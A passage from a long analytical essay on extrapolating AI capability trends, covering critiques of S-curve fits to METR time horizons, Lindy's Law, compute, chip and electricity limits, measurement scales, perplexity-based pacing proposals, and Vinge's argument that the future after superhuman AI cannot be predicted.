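The idea behind this model is better than its fit to the data. Ge and colleagues prove that if several technologies multiply together and their S-curves are evenly staggered, the total keeps rising until the last inflection point and levels off soon afterwards. Each new technology takes over as gains from the previous one slow. On this view, METR's straight line reflects successive breakthroughs, and extending it means predicting more of them. They leave it to people who know the field to judge whether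 another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

The statistical case for the S-curves is weak, as the paper largely admits. The single S-curve had a squared error of 27 on the horizons themselves, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. But only the single S-curve was fitted by minimising that error. METR's exponential was fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, and the two-part model to success rates on individual tasks. The same mismatch undermined the case for the hyperbola of 2025. The S-curve models also have more parameters, and all the scores were calculated on the data used for fitting.

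Ge and colleagues also tried a version of the two-part model with exponentials in place of S-curves, and its score shows how little the comparison means. METR's plain exponential is the special case of that version in which the reasoning contribution is zero, so the version could have matched METR's score. Instead it scored 2,875, more than eight times worse. A gap that large can only come from how the researchers fitted the models, so it can't be evidence about the shape of AI progress.

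They say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, keeps that aim in its abstract, but its title makes the firmer claim that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially".

### What the next models did

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He identifies his target only as a Wharton team's analysis of METR's data in early 2026, which matches this paper, since two of its three authors work at Wharton. He shows that the next model released landed far above the predicted curve, and he ranks the analysis first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame".

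The paper is dated 9 February 2026, but METR's results had already passed the single S-curve's implied ceiling. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December, and by mid-January the best horizon there was about five hours. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a corrected horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter by itself, particularly as METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. But when Nguyen and Fithian redrew the chart in May with models up to Claude Mythos, it still showed an exponential rise.

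None of this tests the two-part model, because its predictions matched METR's exponential until July. METR's November report is a better test. By then, under the model, time horizons should have been levelling off, but they were still doubling about every 3.6 months. A defender could reply that a new technology, perhaps AI's growing part in AI research, had started its own S-curve. That might be true, but if every failure to level off counts as another breakthrough, no one can use the model to predict when a ceiling will come.

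The second item in Alexander's list is a set of solar power forecasts that the researcher A. E. Hoekstra collected from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Year after year, the report projected that new installations would level off or even fall slightly, while actual deployment kept growing at much the same rate. The third item is the United Nations' projections of falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline about to ease.

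These cases show that experts can predict a bend too early many times in a row, but not how often that happens, because Alexander chose forecasts that all erred in the same direction. People have also extended trends for too long, as with the doomsday equation. Alexander's example of a real ceiling is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

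### Alexander's two rules

Alexander's first rule is to understand the process behind the trend. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can work out the ceiling without guessing from early case counts. An engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet. Forecasters understand part of the process behind AI progress, such as what data centres cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding new methods.

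When we lack that knowledge, the second rule is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. Alexander calls this Lindy's Law and illustrates it with two geysers. If one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago, only the second is likely to erupt in the next hour.

The rule follows from assuming that the forecaster arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Let T be its age and f the fraction of its life that has passed, with every value of f equally likely. The time remaining is

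R = T(1 − f)/f

There is an even chance that f is below one half, in which case R is longer than T. With 90% probability f lies between 0.05 and 0.95, which puts R between T/19 and 19T. The chance that the trend ends within x years is x/(T + x). Alexander sets T to seven years and gets a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

For a trend that began in early 2019, about seven and three-quarter years ago, the 90% range runs from five months to 147 years. The answer changes a lot with the starting date:

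| Trend | Age in years | 90% range for time remaining | Chance it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in training compute, since 2010 | 16.9 | 11 months to 321 years | 11% |
| Time horizons, since 2019 | 7.75 | 5 months to 147 years | 21% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, since 2024 | 2.9 | 2 months to 55 years | 41% |

In every row the top of the range is 361 times the bottom. That makes the range useless for choosing a date, and the long end is absurd for anything that doubles several times a year. The range is more useful as a check on overconfidence. Somebody who is sure that growth on the 2019 trend will stop next year is claiming to have evidence that raises the probability from 11% to near certainty.

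The rule also gives a trend reasonable odds of lasting a few more years. At the pace since 2019, year-long tasks are about 43 months away, and a trend that old has a 68% chance of lasting that long. At the faster pace they are 22 months away, but that trend is younger, so its chance of lasting until then is 61%. Neither figure accounts for anything we know about AI.

The rule assumes that we are looking at the curve at a random moment, which is doubtful here. METR started charting time horizons because models had become good enough to be worth testing on long tasks, and people argue about the chart now because it is steep. Sandberg and colleagues cite published criticism of the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's earlier version of the rule. They add that even if the rule works for the timing of a bend, it doesn't work for the ceiling. An S-curve is close to its bottom or top most of the time,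 so halfway up is the least likely place to find it.

Any real knowledge of a limit should therefore override the second rule. The limits that are easiest to measure are on AI's inputs.

### Nvidia's revenue and the size of the world

Most of the money spent on AI computing passes through the chipmaker Nvidia. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103% from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Four such quarters make $463 billion. Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses International Monetary Fund projections, puts world output at $123.6 trillion, 267 times as much. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at 103% a year, it would equal that output in 7.9 years, in late 2034. If world output grew by 5% a year, this would take only about six months longer.

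One company's sales can't match the output of the entire world, so a trend has to break before then. Nvidia's growth will almost certainly slow. Otherwise the world economy would have to start doubling every year or so. A believer in an intelligence explosion might expect that, but it would be a far stranger break from trend than a slowdown at Nvidia.

The arithmetic gives only the latest date by which the curve must bend. Nvidia's revenue could level off at 1% of today's world output, which it would reach in spring 2028, or at 10%, which it would reach in mid-2031, and this year's accounts would look the same in either case.

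The newest figures can support either side. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, 12% more than in the last one. The next quarter has an extra week, so average weekly revenue would rise only about 4%, after quarterly revenue rose 20% in the last quarter. But companies often forecast cautiously, and Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which it probably wouldn't have allowed if it expected demand to flatten.

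### What happened to the 2018 compute trend

The same kind of arithmetic applied to an earlier AI trend. OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. OpenAI warned that cost would eventually limit this growth. But the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, and the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, though it wrote that past trends alone couldn't show how long.

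A doubling time of 3.4 months means 11.5-fold growth a year. If chips had kept improving at their recent rate of 49% a year, spending on the largest run would have had to grow nearly eightfold a year to sustain the trend. Starting from $5 million in 2018, spending would have reached the world's whole hardware budget in 2024. Anyone who did this calculation in 2018 could have been certain that the trend would break by then.

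The trend broke much sooner. According to Lyzhov's figures, growth slowed sharply between 2018 and 2020, when the largest runs still cost a tiny fraction of $1 trillion, and then picked up again.

OpenAI's figures imply that training AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, took about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, or 3,300 times as many, so compute doubled every eight months on average. Extrapolating the earlier 3.4-month doubling time would have given a figure about 50,000 times too high. But a forecaster who expected compute to level off because the money was running out would have missed the 3,300-fold increase.

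An S-curve would have been a poor guide to this history, because growth dropped to a slower pace without approaching a ceiling. The calculation based on money gave a correct outer limit, but growth slowed years before that limit. Nvidia's 2034 date is also best read as an outer limit.

### Chips, memory and electricity

The physical limits are closer than the financial one. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute for the largest language models is still growing fivefold a year. If both rates continue, the largest run's share of new chips will double every year. Even a 1% share would reach 100% in under seven years, although longer training runs would delay this slightly.

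AI companies have so far grown faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. It also finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because developers are getting more work out of each chip. A chip shortage would therefore slow AI by less than the chip figures alone suggest.

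The largest sites are growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The biggest known AI data centre, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, a growth rate of about 2.2-fold a year. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so companies must already have started on most of the very large sites that will be running in late 2028. This gives forecasters about two years of warning, and it is the kind of knowledge that Alexander's first rule depends on. Epoch AI still expects current trends in compute and cost to continue through 2030.

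Memory supply is tighter. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). AI's share can therefore double only once more, and after that its memory supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers add capacity.

The International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice what they use now. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. The agency says slow grid connections limit growth, as do shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory).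 Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers won't build them all.

OpenAI's power use can't keep growing at its recent rate for long without exceeding that projection. Its computing sites drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If its power use keeps tripling every year, OpenAI alone will draw about 114 gigawatts by autumn 2029. Sustained for a year, that would use the full 1,000 terawatt-hours.

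The projection comes from the same *World Energy Outlook* that kept underestimating solar power, so it could well be too low. But even if it were raised, data centres would still have to wait just as long for grid connections. Better chips help, since OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold while its electricity use grew less than tenfold, but they don't close a gap this large. Growth in AI companies' power use is much more likely than not to slow markedly before 2030. Because algorithms also improve, growth in test scores or time horizons needn't slow at the same time or by as much.

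### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

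On a steep curve, a six-week delay is hard to see. Even if all AI progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at a doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would be only 23% lower than without the pause, a difference well within METR's margin of error. The actual effect is probably far smaller, since only one company has delayed one training run. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) models the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

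The 14-day wait is shorter, but it applies to every new frontier model. If every improvement at every company had to wait 14 days, generation times could never fall below two weeks, and by Ord's theorem the curve could have no vertical asymptote. One company's experiment falls far short of that condition. A longer pause across several companies could bend the curve well before money or electricity does, but forecasters can't predict the date of such a pause from past data because it depends on decisions people haven't made yet.

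## What a higher score says about the world

Suppose the fast projection from METR's November figures turns out exactly right, and the best model in late 2028 has a time horizon of 2,740 hours. A company deciding how many programmers to hire would still have to work out what that model could do in its own offices, because the time horizon is much more loosely related to the ability the company cares about than it appears from the smooth trend lines.

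### Order, intervals and ratios

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, because they show who was faster but not by how much. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale. Every degree is the same size, so we can say that one day warmed up twice as much as another. But the scale has no natural zero, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. To say that one amount is twice another, we need a ratio scale, such as length or money. Anyone who says AI is accelerating assumes at least an interval scale, and anyone who says it has become ten times better assumes a ratio scale.

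Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no good y-axis, because the available measures can do little more than rank AI systems. Inferring ability from a test score takes two steps, first from the score to the skill the test was meant to measure, and then from that skill to general ability. A reasonable correlation at each step is enough to preserve the ranking, but preserving the size of a gap requires both links to be almost exact. A pupil who scores 60% in a French exam probably speaks better French than one who scores 40%, but that doesn't mean their French is 50% better.

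Whether growth looks exponential can depend entirely on the unit. Lewis found that each extra 6 percentage points of METR's tasks that a model completes goes with roughly one doubling of its time horizon. Four imaginary models might then look like this:

| Release | Tasks completed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 50% | 1 hour |
| Month 6 | 56% | 2 hours |
| Month 12 | 62% | 4 hours |
| Month 18 | 68% | 8 hours |

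For the same models, a chart of the middle column shows a straight line that rises 12 points a year, while a chart of the last column shows an exponential that quadruples every year. Charts of the ECI and of time horizons differ in much the same way.

Lewis suspects that the exponential comes from how long tasks take people rather than from AI. When a task gets steadily harder, the time a person needs for it tends to multiply, so a horizon measured in human time would grow exponentially even if AI improved in equal steps. Treating minutes as a direct measure of capability also gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the gain in minutes between these neighbouring versions was larger than all the progress before it. Measured in doublings, the gain was 1.3, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which seems a more accurate picture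 of the progress. Minutes may still be the better scale for some purposes, since employers pay for work by the hour and a machine that can do a job twice as long may be worth about twice as much.

The same argument gives some reason to doubt the 2024 speed-up, which appeared in both the ECI and time horizons. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress will look faster once models reach them. The ECI similarly combines older benchmarks with ones released since 2024, which separate models about 1.5 times as sharply. Many of the newer benchmarks test reasoning, and they appeared just as reasoning models arrived. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. But if it is even partly right, the two curves steepening together is weaker evidence of a real speed-up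 than two independent findings would be.

### Ten times longer is not always the same step

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's unit directly, using its results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2 t)

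Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the AI system's ability and β is a slope that all the systems share. The curve f may rise or stay level but can't fall. METR assumes the special case in which f is a straight line.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve predicted results for tasks left out of the fit better than the straight one did on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's accuracy measures. The gain came largely from systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, which are mostly from the GPT-4 era.

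The effect is largest for early progress on METR's chart. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-3.5's horizon at about 30 seconds and GPT-4's at four minutes, an eightfold rise. Another eightfold rise, to 32 minutes, falls almost entirely within the flat stretch, so it took much less improvement than its height on the chart implies.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and they found that human time predicts AI success well across METR's suite as a whole. When they plotted each system's ability, α, instead of its horizon and rescaled it, the result was almost identical to METR's published chart. This suggests that METR's chart may show ability well, even though labelling the axis in hours is doubtful. But that label made the chart easy to understand. Beyond 30 hours, the limit of the suite Nguyen and Fithian analysed, the curve could flatten or steepen again, and checks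 that assume a straight line wouldn't detect it.

### "5,000 times more capable than GPT-4"

It is easy to read a doubling in task length as a doubling in ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for example, presents METR's finding as AI getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The claim that AI will be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030 relies on the same reading. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which take 86 months at seven months each. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives May 2030.

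This is reasonable as a forecast of task length. GPT-4's four minutes times 5,000 is 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work. The forecast may even be too cautious, since by February 2026 Opus 4.6 had a horizon 180 times as long as GPT-4's, and doubling every seven months would have made it only 32 times as long.

Saying that one model is some number of times "more capable" than another is a mistake, because the multiple depends on the measure. GPT-5's time horizon was 34 times GPT-4's. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text. The ECI has no natural zero, so one model's score can't be meaningfully expressed as a multiple of another's.

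The 5,000-fold figure is unstable even within METR's data. METR's January revision cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which makes any later model's multiple of it 2.3 times larger even if the later model's horizon hasn't changed. Nearly three of the 12.3 doublings also fall between four and 30 minutes, where a task's length is only weakly related to its difficulty. Starting the count at 30 minutes reduces 5,000 to about 670. The smaller figure doesn't measure capability any better, and the defensible forecast is the one about two-month software tasks.

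### Knowing the height without knowing the event

Even a forecaster who drops the multiples has the harder problem of saying what happens when AI reaches a given score. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two, but objects that people want to know what changes in the world as the line rises. Nobody could have worked out in advance how well a model with a given text-prediction score would play chess without building and testing it. Similarly, nobody knows at what score AI would be able to kill everyone, so extending the line doesn't show when that would happen.

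OpenAI has since published the kind of data the argument needs. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, disclosed how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If p is the probability a model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, then

loss = −(average of ln p), and perplexity = e^loss

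A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as it would be about a coin toss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 over that drop in loss.

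So the loss fell by less than a quarter between an early chatbot and a system that could do original mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That seems right, as far as anyone has shown. A forecaster in 2023 who knew that the loss would reach 0.76 would have had no basis for predicting mathematical discovery rather than, say, slightly better autocomplete.

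### Perplexity as a limit

Pachocki thinks the many techniques behind a modern model mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Pachocki therefore argues that AI companies should agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Companies could set such limits without knowing which ability appears at which loss, but the limits would only work if models with a higher loss weren't more capable and dangerous than models with a lower one.

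Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own curve. But the loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes later and has driven much of the recent progress. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's reply that make the problem plain:

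| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but comes third on the index. So when models differ in their later training, loss may not even rank them correctly. Kaplan also objected that developers can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the format of the test, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their heights.

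In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among downloadable reasoning models, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier of those models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect. Kaplan's objections are much stronger against using perplexity as the only limit than against including it among several.

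### Benchmark hours and office hours

Time horizons have a related weakness, because METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the answer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people timed doing them small and biased. METR itself found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code that passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

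Naam tried to measure the gap using task data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the real one for OpenAI's model and 41 times for Google's. Naam estimated that the best model available on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that the companies' agents were 80% reliable only on work that takes a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

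The benchmark side of this comparison is an estimate, because Naam converted ECI scores into METR-style hours instead of using measured horizons. The first objection Naam addresses is that the ECI may be the wrong measure for this. The conversion does magnify small errors. If 14 ECI points correspond to a tenfold rise in horizon, each roughly a year's progress, an error of five points changes the ratio by a factor of 2.3. But explaining away a 33-fold gap would take an error of 21 points, more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

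Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. That could explain part of the larger ratios, which compare the best model anywhere with OpenAI's and Google's internal work, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's model with itself.

Naam also answers critics who point to impossible tasks, but their objection could matter a great deal. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff give an agent are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. If success falls off with task length as it did for that model, the impossible tasks alone make the measured horizon at 80% success four times shorter. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, no agent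 could reach 80% at any task length.

Other figures from OpenAI suggest that many of the failures have some cause other than task length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. That puts their 50% horizon somewhere near those lengths, more than ten times the 12 minutes at which they are 80% reliable. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's tasks, the ratio was four. The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

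This also helps reconcile Naam's figure of minutes with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some well-defined tasks of that length and still fail at one in five short, messy ones. OpenAI added that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of agents' work.

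If the gap between benchmark performance and performance in office work stayed at 33 times, office work would only lag by about five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's recent pace and 35 months at the older one. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues from four months of OpenAI's figures, the lag is growing too, and the resulting error would be largest in long projections.

### Judgement and slow feedback

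Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where a computer can't check the answer immediately. Success in choosing a research direction, for example, may be ill-defined or take months to confirm. According to Newsroom America, METR's November tests included some work of this kind. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

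METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings are ordinal, so they show that models improved, but we can't use two of them to fit a doubling time or calculate when models will reach the next grade. Matt Putz, who contributed to the METR report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

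We can learn only a limited amount about recursive self-improvement from a time-horizon forecast, because the process requires choosing worthwhile experiments as well as writing the code for them. The steep, well-measured curve covers the coding, while the evidence about judgement consists of a few tests and a change of grade.

### What the lines can still predict

A forecaster can still predict how models will rank. Models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others, which is why the ECI can combine benchmarks. The ranking can also stay much the same when the formula changes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied two success curves to a set of mathematical programming problems. The resulting rankings agreed closely and the horizons were similar in size, although the paper warns that these horizons describe that benchmark and are not fixed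 properties of a model.

Dates also depend less on the unit than multiples do. If g is any rule that relabels the scale without changing the order, then

A(t) ≥ a exactly when g(A(t)) ≥ g(a)

The day on which a model first completes half of METR's eight-hour tasks is therefore the same whether we plot hours, logarithms or the share of tasks completed. But to predict that day, a forecaster has to find a scale on which the trend is straight and hope that it stays straight, though the scale doesn't have to measure "true" capability. METR's fit doesn't use release dates, so the straight line against time is a real regularity and a sensible basis for forecasting results on more tasks of the same kind.

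When a curve is steep, uncertainty about the threshold has less effect on the forecast date. The *AI 2027* forecasters disagreed about whether a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half or of ten years, a factor of 80. That is 6.3 doublings, which would move the date by 23 months at the recent pace or 44 at the older one. This is a good answer to the threshold argument if some finite horizon would be enough. It fails if no horizon on METR's tasks would suffice because the missing ability is judgement. It also offers little help with a catastrophe that can happen only once, since no earlier case shows even roughly where the threshold lies.

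For ordinary outcomes, a forecaster can avoid the problem of units by tracking the outcome itself, such as the share of AI-written code that maintainers accept or the share of research tasks that agents finish without help. OpenAI and Google have only just begun to publish such figures, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula, errors in the estimated growth rate will be the main source of error in any forecast more than a few months ahead.

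## Whether events after the vertical can be predicted

The error in a forecast grows steadily the further ahead a curve is projected, and Farmer and Lafond's formula includes no date at which forecasting has to stop. The belief in such a date comes from a separate argument by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, that people can no longer foresee events once something more intelligent than people is causing them, whether or not any curve reaches infinity.

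### Ulam, Good and Vinge

The text that people usually cite first is Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*. It recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam doesn't date the conversation or make clear whether he or von Neumann used the phrase. He also wrote the first draft in haste to meet a deadline, according to a letter in Oppenheimer and Ulam's *Ulam Obituary* (1957), so the exact wording isn't very reliable. Taken literally, the phrase means that human life would change beyond recognition, and a forecaster can predict a change of that kind.

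In mathematics, an essential singularity is different from an asymptote. The function 1/x grows without limit as x falls towards zero. If x can be a complex number, the function e^(1/x) takes every value except zero infinitely often, no matter how close to zero x is kept. If Ulam and von Neumann used "essential singularity" in its technical sense, they had in mind a point where every pattern breaks down, which is closer to Vinge's idea than infinite growth is. They may have meant only that the change would be fundamental.

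In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how progress could go vertical. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He didn't call the aftermath unpredictable, and he forecast that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

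Vinge added the idea that prediction has a limit. In the 2008 interview that makes up most of Orban (2024), *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he recalls using the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In it he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and predicted that the world would pass far beyond human understanding.

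*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, gives the fullest statement of the view that events after the vertical cannot be predicted. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge reached this view partly through fiction. Writers who extrapolated technology carefully had once been able to set unknowable events millions of years ahead, but now they ran into "an opaque wall across the future" within decades. Vinge made the strongest claim in a remark collected by Elon University, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

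*Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) distinguishes three ideas that people often conflate. The first school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict when it will cross important thresholds. The second expects Good's intelligence explosion. The third, Vinge's, holds that nobody can predict the future once smarter-than-human minds exist. The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of such minds to describe the computers of 2099 has to reject Vinge's strong claim. They also have to reject the strong explosion claim, because faster minds would speed up chip design.

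A forecaster who extrapolates the curve until it goes vertical and then stops forecasting relies on the first school's method up to that point and on Vinge's claim after it. The method's success so far is not evidence for Vinge's claim, which needs its own argument.

### Who or what drives events

Vinge's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After the vertical, minds more capable than ours drive events.
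2. Predicting what such a mind will choose takes the abilities it has.
3. So we can't predict events after the vertical.

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson (1998) asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and some of them doubted its first premise. The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slow human organisations. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that people and bacteria both have a good claim to dominate the Earth, because they need different things from it. AI might similarly dominate some areas of life and leave others about as predictable as they are now.

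Vinge accepted that people and superhuman minds might coexist, but thought such minds would soon have their own infrastructure and no longer depend on people. If so, More's brake is temporary, though it could still matter a lot to a forecaster. If AI needed ten years to build factories and power stations that it could run alone, human institutions would keep shaping events for ten years after the vertical, and we know something about how those institutions behave.

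The premise also covers two kinds of mind that Vinge distinguished. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks like a person but much faster. Its choices are roughly those a person would make with far more time to think, so they needn't be especially mysterious. A "strongly superhuman" mind thinks in a qualitatively better way. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might never reach a human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. The opaque wall that blocks prediction requires the strong kind, and we can't tell from a steep curve on METR's chart which kind is coming.

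Hans Moravec, a roboticist, gave Vinge another reply at the 1982 conference. He said that people who took part in the transition would find it smooth and intelligible, and that he intended to be one of them. Vinge conceded to Orban that the unintelligibility might not matter if people became smarter along the way. Forecasters in the 2040s might then understand their own decade well, but that does little to help someone writing a forecast in 2026.

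So the first premise is plausible for the long run but doubtful for the first years, when people, companies and physical delays would probably still determine much of what happens.

### What a weak chess player can predict

Yudkowsky illustrated the second premise with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A player weaker than Deep Blue can't always predict its next move. If they could, they could make the same move in their own games and would play as well as Deep Blue.

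But the proof rules out only a perfect list. A weak player can predict some moves, such as the obvious recapture of a queen, and can also predict who will win. Under the Elo rating system, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the gap between the two ratings. A gap of 400 points gives 0.91, 800 gives 0.99 and 1,200 gives 0.999. As the gap grows, the weaker player finds the moves harder to predict and the result easier. The second premise is therefore false as a general rule, because greater ability in the other mind makes some predictions more reliable.

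The chess prediction depends on knowing the players' goals. If a champion is letting a child win, the champion's moves are just as hard to foresee, but the forecast of the result will be wrong. The prediction also depends on fixed rules, since neither player can add a queen or bribe the referee, and on ratings calculated from a long record of games.

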